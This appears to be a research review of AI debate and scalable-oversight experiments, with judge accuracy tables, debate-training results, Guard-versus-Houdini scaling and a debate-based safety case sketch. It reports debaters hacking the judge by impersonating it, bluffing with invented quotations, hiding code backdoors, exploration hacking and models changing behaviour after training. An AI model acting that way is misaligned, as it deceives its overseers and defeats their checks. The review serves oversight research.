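Carro and colleagues had 507 people and eight language models judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate and then chose again. About half of the people started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

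The table shows how accurate the judges were before and after reading. The models in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
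| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The accuracy of people who talked to a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison favours debate, but less clearly than the debate group's 16-point gain suggests, because that group happened to start ten points lower. It finished nine points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 90 and 80 people, the sizes implied by the percentages. Another group read debates in the same way, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before its members began discussing them. Carro and colleagues give a combined accuracy of 61.3% for people who read a debate, which is clearly better than guessing but still means nearly four wrong verdicts in ten.

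An overseer could act on a verdict only when the judge is confident in it. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a similar rule kept 65% of the questions and gave 94% accuracy, but those judges had genuine quotations to rely on.

The AI judges in the table gained less from debate than people did, but all of them except Gemma-3-4B ended up more accurate than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time after debate lowered its score. The models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so debate could help them little and could make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other proprietary models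 hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it started from the true belief and less accurate when it started from the false one, so debate mainly reinforced its starting belief. Carro and colleagues told the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to abandon it if given good reasons, so these results may partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

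### Juries

A debater can win by playing to a single judge's bias. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, citing an argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that a varied jury might prevent this.

Voting helped human judges. The accuracy of their group decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. With AI judges, no kind of voting made a significant difference, and neither did enlarging the panel from three judges to seven.

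Discussion among copies of one model did some harm. On three-judge panels that did not have to agree, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of this kind from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the personas. An overseer who wants an AI jury should still avoid filling it with copies of one model, since they will tend to make the same mistakes.

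### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method in which either side can concede, unlike in a standard debate. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five turns. The judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

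This experiment used pairs of different models instead of copies: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Jiang and colleagues chose 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
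| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and tasks. Its advantage averaged 4.3 points with the first pair of models and 21.3 with the second. The advantage was largest with the weakest judges, and debate did slightly better with stronger ones.

Debate looks very poor here, because one of the two answers was always right and a judge could have scored 50% by picking at random. The result for disagreement resolution is also less impressive than it appears. The more accurate model in each pair averaged 64.6% on these questions, so an overseer who knew which model that was could have done slightly better than the full procedure by always accepting its first answer.

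The judge also had very little influence. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore measures how well two models can settle a question between themselves. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and say that a dishonest one would make their method as vulnerable as debate. It could be more vulnerable than debate, because a persuasive dishonest model could talk the honest one out of the right answer, and the judge would then see no disagreement.

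### Training with debate

The models in the experiments so far were only prompted to argue. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, and training could change how they argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate, using reading-comprehension questions.

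The largest experiment without hidden information comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model tries many answers and an AI judge's approval serves as the reward. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task well. The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The questions were competition mathematics problems. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared three protocols:

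- **A:** Alice solves the problem, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **AB:** Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

The same model plays both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether to accept Alice's answer. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favor, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes are in favor, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

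With protocol A, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. These remarks appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With protocol AB, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% with protocol A and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

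The comparison is weaker because the debate models learned at a quarter of the usual rate and spent only half their training on solving problems, and a model that learns more slowly may also take longer to start hacking. However, both players had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards. The statistical analysis also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge overstates the certainty about which peak is higher.

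### Weakening the judge

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. This reduced the judge's run-time compute, so of these experiments, it comes closest to deliberately creating a compute gap. The weakened judge probably could not solve the problems itself.

With the weak judge, each extra turn helped. The judge remained most reliable with ABA, less so with AB and least with A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Accuracy with ABA nearly matched that of the normal judge with AB. Alice's reply had not helped with the normal judge, so extra turns may help more when the judge is weaker.

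The transcripts were less encouraging. In AB, Bob relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. In ABA, Alice responded with capitals and accusations of her own. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, but neither debater argued the way proponents of debate hope models will.

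Bob's reward explains much of this, because he is rewarded more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it is correct. The usual prompt told him to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack. Training also overrode Alice's prompt, which helped the overseer. When she was told to give wrong answers, training for the judge's approval led her back to solving the problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than an aim the model has learned.

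### Debaters that exploit the judge

Khan and colleagues had already found that language model judges favoured longer arguments and arguments in a particular position, so they limited the length of arguments and presented every debate in both orders. Training makes such biases more dangerous because it rewards debaters for exploiting them.

Early versions of the DeepMind experiment did not limit the length of Bob's criticism. He wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, although at 150 words he was more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. A drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

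Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a different outcome. The solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When solutions are mostly correct, a critic has few real errors to report and can win only by inventing some. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty.

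*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school-level arithmetic problems with AI judges supplying the reward. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions rather than exotic tricks.

It is also hard to train a critic to persuade a judge of the truth. In one test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, and he learned to do it well. He improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. Bob could therefore recognize a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge, and improving Bob further might not help much.

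### Why the results differ

These experiments handicap the judge in different ways, and they also differ in what the judge can check.

| Study | The judge's disadvantage | What the judge could check | The debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Could not see the story | Verified quotations | Prompted, with assigned answers |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden article in three tasks, lower ability in most others | Verified quotations, or the problem itself | Prompted, with assigned answers |
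| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Lower ability | The problem and the whole solution | Prompted, and free to agree |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Less expertise or lower benchmark scores | Only what it already knew | Prompted, with assigned answers |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Lower ability | The problem itself | Prompted, each defending its own answer |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Lower ability, and in one version less reasoning | The problem and the whole solution | Trained |

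Debate helps most reliably when it gives the judge information that the judge lacks but can check, such as a verified quotation or an input that makes a program fail. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story. The people who read about supersonic aircraft had no such protection and could only decide which account sounded more plausible, so their smaller gain is about what one would expect.

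A very weak judge, such as Gemma 7B in 2024 or Qwen3-4B in 2026, can't make use of a good objection, and a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them. Nobody has found a single measure that locates the useful range in between. Human judges don't fit the pattern well either, because they still benefited even though Carro and colleagues estimated that they were the furthest behind the debater.

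Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task but often failed to beat the judge alone. A claim that debate "works" may therefore mean only that it is better than listening to an AI that argues for a falsehood half the time. Training also matters. Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments hardly affected accuracy in those experiments, whereas full training brought out both the benefits of debate and its worst tactics. Experiments with prompted models may underestimate both.

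None of these studies reports the judge's disadvantage as a ratio of compute, but the names of some open models give their size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the programming tasks of Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters were about 3.5 times the judge's size, but not when they were 6 or 9 times its size. Three pairs are too few to establish a limit, and size is only a rough guide to compute. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that debate would help when the gap is a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

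### What equal debaters leave untested

When both debaters are copies of one model, the critic can usually understand whatever the other copy has written. An overseer who relies on an older or smaller critic can't assume this. Studying that case requires experiments that give the two sides different sampling budgets or fit curves to the results of unequal contests. The disagreement experiment paired different models, but it doesn't address this case because both models were trying to find the right answer.

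In most of the experiments, the dishonest debater was also only a model trained to be honest that had been told to defend a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that such training may make models worse at arguing for falsehoods, which would make debate look safer than it is. A model with its own reasons to deceive might make the flaw in its solution hard to find, or cooperate with a critic that is a copy of itself. None of these experiments included either strategy.

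The experiments also did not test the protocols behind the theorems. The judges read whole transcripts of a few hundred words instead of ruling on one step of an enormous argument, and the critics could read each solution in full. Obfuscated arguments therefore had little chance to appear. Elasky and colleagues say the concern about such arguments does not directly apply to their format.

In a preliminary experiment that bears on unequal debaters, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against a critic that did not learn, much as a developer might train a new model against an older one it trusts. These runs did no better than training with no critic, and the researchers concluded that Bob has to be trained together with Alice. They give no figures for these runs, and the critic may have been weak because it lacked practice with this judge rather than ability. A developer who plans to use an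 older model as a fixed critic should still test whether it provides any protection by the end of training, when the new model has had the most practice at winning.

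## Experiments between AI systems of unequal strength

An overseer who checks a new model with an older one needs to know how an honest AI fares against a stronger dishonest one. Very few experiments test this, and the one that comes closest has no judge. In others, the questions have no right answers, or the overseer works without an AI helper. Most of the experiments pair models of unequal strength, so they vary capability without measuring compute. Only Khan and colleagues, in 2024, gave the same debater different amounts of compute.

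### Adding one stronger model to a panel

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three language models on mathematics problems. Each model answered alone, then read the other two answers in full and revised its own, and the panel repeated this up to four times. For each pairing, the researchers began with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a different model, the partner, and looked at how the two remaining copies did. An honest partner tried to solve the problem. A dishonest partner received the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, with instructions to defend the wrong one.

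These discussions have no judge and are scored by how often the two copies answer correctly, so the experiment measures how readily one model gives way to another. This matters for an AI reviewer that may change its assessment after reading the author's defence, but is less relevant to a debater that has to argue for a fixed side whatever the opponent says.

The gap in the table is the partner's accuracy minus the other model's, both measured before any discussion. The last two columns give the change after one revision, compared with a panel of three copies. All figures are in percentage points.

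| Two copies of | Partner | Gap | Wrong answers corrected, honest partner | Right answers abandoned, dishonest partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −9.7 | +4.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | −4.8 | +13.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash | +3.5 | +15.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +4.3 | +15.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | +4.8 | +44.1 | +24.5 |
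| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | +14.7 | +32.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | +23.3 | +6.3 | +11.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | +48.4 | +22.1 |

Nilayam and colleagues call the result a capability gate, meaning that a partner makes a substantial difference only if it is better at the task than the models it joins. Across all nine pairings, the share of wrong answers that the copies corrected rose by an average of 20.4 points with an honest partner. The average rise was 26.9 points in the six pairings with a stronger partner and 7.3 in the three with a weaker one. Overall accuracy rose by 9.6 points with a stronger partner and by only 0.5 with a weaker one.

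A partner's relative strength also affects how much harm it does. A stronger dishonest partner made the copies abandon right answers 10.2 points more often, and a weaker one 0.4 points more often. Across the nine pairings, the size of the strength gap correlates with the gain in accuracy from an honest partner (r = .862) and with how often a dishonest partner talked the copies out of a right answer (r = .780). Several pairings share the same models, so these correlations may not hold for other pairings.

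The harm varied widely between models. All three big losses were in Llama models, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B lost about one point each time. Llama-8B abandoned far more right answers when its partner was only 4.8 points better, yet Qwen-72B barely changed when its partner was 14.7 points better. The gap between the models is therefore a poor guide on its own, and an overseer who has to rely on a weaker model should test how easily that model abandons right answers.

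Two further pairings kept Qwen-7B as the weaker model and changed only its partner. It gained 7.9 points from an honest Gemma-3-12B, which was 9.1 points better, and 16.9 from GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points better. When Qwen-7B was wrong and its partner was right, it switched to the right answer about equally often with either partner (62% of the time with Gemma and 60% with GPT-OSS). Nilayam and colleagues call this rate reception. Multiplying it by the gap between the models predicts the gain closely, although they point out that part of the fit follows from how they define the two quantities.

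After four revisions, the copies of Qwen-7B were 21.4 points more accurate with the honest GPT-OSS than without it, and 6.2 points less accurate with the dishonest one, a difference of 27.6 points. The difference was smaller with Gemma, at 19.0 points, because honest Gemma helped less. Dishonest Gemma still left the copies about 7.9 points less accurate than they were without it. Gemma also kept to its wrong answer through every round only 69% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-OSS, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of capability.

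Interacting with other models can lower a model's accuracy even when the gap in strength is small. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, a weaker, dishonest Qwen-7B had little effect on Gemma-3-12B after one revision, but had lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points after four. A dishonest copy of Gemma lowered it by 9.5 points. Weak models can also lower the accuracy of a stronger honest one. Gemma-2B's accuracy fell from 61% to 49% over four revisions alongside two copies of Llama-1B, though this test used only 100 problems.

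If the overseer knows that the stronger partner is honest, there is little reason to hold the discussion. The discussion used between 41 and 87 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as asking the stronger model once, and even the panel's best round beat that single answer in only three of nine pairings. If the overseer doesn't know whether the partner is honest, a partner strong enough to help a great deal may instead do serious harm.

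### Debaters with different sampling budgets

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, a debater could write several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most persuasive. A debater that writes 16 versions uses about 16 times as much compute on writing as one that writes a single version. The researchers built 20 debaters from four models, and some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater played four matches against different opponents, about the science-fiction stories that the judge could not see.

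The model behind a debater mattered more than how many versions of an argument it sampled. For GPT-4-Turbo, writing more versions helped up to 16, but 32 brought no further improvement. Khan and colleagues suspect that a more random sampling setting held back the debater with 32 versions, so the true limit could be higher. For the same number of calls to the model, choosing among many versions worked better than combining selection with revision.

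These results suggest that an honest debater with an older model cannot easily catch up by sampling more. But the evidence is from 2024, and today's models typically use extra run-time compute to reason for longer before answering. Nobody has repeated the tournament with reasoning budgets instead of extra samples.

### Whether truth makes up for weakness

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The chance that an honest debater beats a dishonest one is then

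P(honest side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − H)/400))

where H is the honest debater's rating for right answers and L is the dishonest debater's rating for wrong ones.

Suppose a weak debater has an overall rating of 100 and a strong one has 200, and each performs 50 points above its rating when it argues for the truth and 50 below when it argues against it. If the weak debater is honest and the strong one is not, both perform at 150 and the match is even. If the strong debater's overall rating were 300, the honest side would win only 36% of the time. Arguing for the truth can therefore make up for some weakness, and the important question is how much.

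In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and the advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. A weak honest debater therefore gets the least help from being right, although a strong dishonest one also loses more by being wrong. The judge could rely on verified quotations from the story, which probably increased the advantage of defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues report accuracy only for debates between copies of one model, so their figures don't show how often the judge was right when the weaker debater was the honest one.

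Being assigned the right answer is also different from believing it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this difference before the 2026 experiment with human judges. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's view. Each model then debated each of the others, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

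All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but strength also mattered. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates and had a rating of 110.7, while Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 12.9. By the Elo formula, Sonnet 4 would beat o3 about 36% of the time, so arguing for what it believed would have to be worth about 98 points to Sonnet 4 to make the match even.

The questions in the 2025 experiment have no right answers, so it can show only that debaters do better when they argue for what they believe. A model that sincerely believes something false would benefit equally. The judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own leanings decided most of the debates. When GPT-5 compared single arguments outside a debate, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. When the researchers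 described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. Letting debaters pick their side, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, could therefore lead both to argue for the view the judge already favours.

### A weaker overseer on its own

If no trustworthy AI is strong enough to help, the weaker system has to judge the stronger one's work by itself. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an early attempt to train models for this, using school mathematics problems. Larger models, the provers, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learned to tell right ones from wrong ones. Some provers earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and others for wrong ones that it accepted.

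Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow. The game was intended as one way to make them more legible, meaning easier to check. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers. Overseers of a system that is better than people will often have no known answers, and the paper leaves training with few or none to future work.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures how a weaker overseer's chances of winning change as its opponent gets stronger. It calls the overseer the Guard and the opponent Houdini. Up to 14 language models played both roles in each of four games.

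| Game | What the Guard does | What Houdini does | What happens with more capable models | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges a debate | Argues as the debaters | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Votes out a hidden killer, as one of five villagers | Plays the killer | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Hides it | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
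| Wargames | Tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | Plays the AI and tries to escape | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 9.4% |

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Each model also has two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. By the same Elo formula as for debaters, a Guard whose game rating is 400 points below its Houdini opponent's wins 9.1% of the time.

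The rates for Mafia, backdoored code and wargames are close to this 9.1%, but the figures measure different things. The table's 400 points are a gap in general rating, which can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game. The table also assumes that the overseer can work through a series of intermediate models and chooses the best number of them.

The figure for debate, 51.7%, is much higher than the others but close to what a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The debate game also compares the judge with the debaters, not a weak honest debater with a strong dishonest one.

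### Curves with two plateaus

The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to change in three stages as its general capability grew. Below some level, the model would be unable to play, and a little more capability would make no difference. Above that level, its game rating would rise linearly with capability. The rating would level off once the model played as well as the game allows.

They tested this by having language models write programs to play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models' programs played badly, and better models' programs won more often, but the improvement stopped once models found the winning method.

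The slope of the middle part of the fitted line determines which side benefits from progress. In the code game, stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, meaning that each one passed the program's normal tests and produced a wrong output on an input that Houdini chose. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape the Guard. Houdini's advantage might therefore level off once nearly every attempt works, or it could start rising again if later models learn to hide their backdoors better. The fitted line is consistent with both outcomes.

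### Overseeing a much stronger system in steps

An overseer might divide a large gap in strength into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the best trusted model has a general rating of 1,200 and the target system has 2,400. Suppose also that game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and that the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. If the trusted model oversees the target directly, it is 800 points behind in the game and succeeds about 1% of the time. If oversight instead proceeds in six steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning all six is 0.76 to the sixth power, or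 about 19%.

The same formula gives the following results for other numbers of steps and for games that favour the Guard less.

| Steps | Size of each step | Guard ahead by 400 | Guard ahead by 300 | Even game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 600 | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 400 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 300 | 16.8% | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 200 | 19.2% | 6.9% | 0.02% |
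| 12 | 100 | 14.0% | 3.7% | Below 0.01% |

Adding steps helps only if the game favours the Guard. In an even game, each extra step adds another chance to fail, and the paper proves that a single step is best. Even in a favourable game, there can be too many steps. In this example, the best chain still fails four times in five.

The results also depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely. An overseer who overestimated the Guard's advantage by 100 points would expect a 19% chance of success when the real chance was 7%. The effect is this large because the error applies to all six steps.

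The data cover a much smaller range than these calculations. The models in the experiments had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a span of 274 points, so no two differed by 400 points. The success rates for that gap come from extending the fitted lines. A chain that ends at 2,400 extends them about a thousand points beyond the strongest model tested, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

Extending straight lines also ignores the upper plateau. If Guards reached their plateau while Houdinis kept improving, neither a stronger Guard nor more steps would help any further. If Houdinis levelled off first, oversight would be easier than the lines predict. Some of the lines are also based on little data. The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general capability.

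A more basic assumption is that when the overseer wins a game, the overseen model becomes trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. An overseer that finds a backdoor in a program learns that the program's author misbehaved. It would still have to retrain or replace the author, and none of the four games tests whether that works. The formula also treats steps as independent, but if each model passed a blind spot on to its successor, one well-hidden flaw could survive the whole chain. Proposals to limit how much more capable each new model may be than the last rely on similar reasoning about steps.

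### Why a compute ratio is not an Elo gap

The gap in Elo points between a developer and someone with a tenth of its compute depends on how much general capability the extra compute provides and how much that capability helps in the particular contest.

A model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. On the hard mathematics problems that Nilayam and colleagues used, Llama-70B answered 44% correctly before discussion, while Qwen-7B, a tenth of its size, answered 59%. Qwen-72B, about ten times the size of Qwen-7B, scored 7.1 points higher than the smaller model, but Gemma-3-12B, less than twice the size of Qwen-7B, scored 9.1 points higher.

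The age of an overseer's model also affects how far its budget goes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one case, an average question on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. On average, an overseer whose model is a year older than the developer's would have to spend about 13 times as much to reach the same score. If the overseer also had a tenth of the developer's budget, its effective disadvantage would be about 130-fold. If its model were instead a year newer, the same small budget would go slightly further than the developer's.

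The 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even within mathematics, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one test and 3.2-fold for another.

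Price also differs from compute. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell six times faster than the price of computing, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the drop. Better models explain some of the rest, and companies may also charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Raw chip speed can be a misleading measure too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's research, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

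Even if general capability could be measured reliably, the effect of a capability gap on oversight would depend on the contest. More capable Houdinis did much better at backdooring code but hardly any better at winning debates or escaping in wargames. An auditor could be equally far behind the developer in all three contests but face a serious problem only with backdoored code.

More compute may also be unable to close the gap between two models. The compute they need to reach a given score can be compared only if both can reach it. GPT-4-Turbo's debating stopped improving at 16 versions of an argument. More compute alone would not help an honest AI that had reached such a limit. It would need a better model or a better way of using its compute.

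## Arguing that a model is safe to deploy when its overseers are weaker

A developer that uses a theorem or a test score to decide whether to deploy a new model also needs reasons to think that the result holds for that model in its intended job. Safety-critical industries set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show if it relied on debate.

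In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to do serious harm. If the model is stronger, the developer can argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that could cause serious harm, in which the developer argues that it won't because debate training has made it honest. They wrote the sketch partly to find out which evidence is missing, and concluded that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

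### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company has an agent that is slightly better than people at AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To argue that it won't, the developer has to defend four claims:

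1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Once the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

### Learning to play the game

The first claim requires a proof that models with realistic amounts of compute can play the game well. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate and assumes that the estimator needs at most polynomially more compute than the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved that a suitable estimator exists, but their estimator may have to run the prover many times. A developer that trains both sides on its own machines might have enough compute for this, but an outside evaluator with a tenth of the developer's compute probably would not.

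The developer then has to show that training produces good debaters. If rewards have levelled off, training has stopped improving them, but better strategies may still exist. Training may miss these strategies because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

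Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking. In one, a trusted model makes many attempts at each argument, and the best attempt sets a rough minimum for what the new model should be able to do. But a much weaker trusted model would set a low standard, which a strong model could meet while still holding back. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap. They also assume that the agent is not capable enough to manipulate its own training.

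The experimental evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind's training runs with a simpler form of debate stayed stable, but Guan and Hou made no clear progress when they tried to train prover-estimator debate.

### Whether winning answers are right

People can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so for the second claim, the sketch compares them with the output of M, an imaginary procedure that would take too much compute to run. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge would rule on each line of debate. The developer has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are nearly always true even after small changes.

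Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these steps, because M would expose flaws that two debaters with limited compute cannot find. Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem only when arguments are stable, and the sketch contains no evidence that arguments about AI research are usually stable. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to give no answer when an argument is unstable, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

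The other step depends on the judge. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if most judges make the same mistake, training can teach the agent to exploit it. The developer therefore has to show that the judge's systematic errors are small, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how small they need to be. A developer could measure the errors in mathematics, where it knows the answers, but the result might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

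An AI that imitates human judges would decide the debates, so the developer also has to show that this AI doesn't deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps to help the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that the judging model is incapable of such scheming. This is easier to argue for a weaker model, but debaters can also fool a weaker model more easily.

M itself could give wrong answers. A debater might use one word in two senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim wouldn't notice. Some correct judgments may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising.

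### Honesty after release

A model could behave well in training and change once it recognises that training is over. The sketch deals with this by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. The developer holds debates about every answer and action, and retrains the agent on the results after every k steps.

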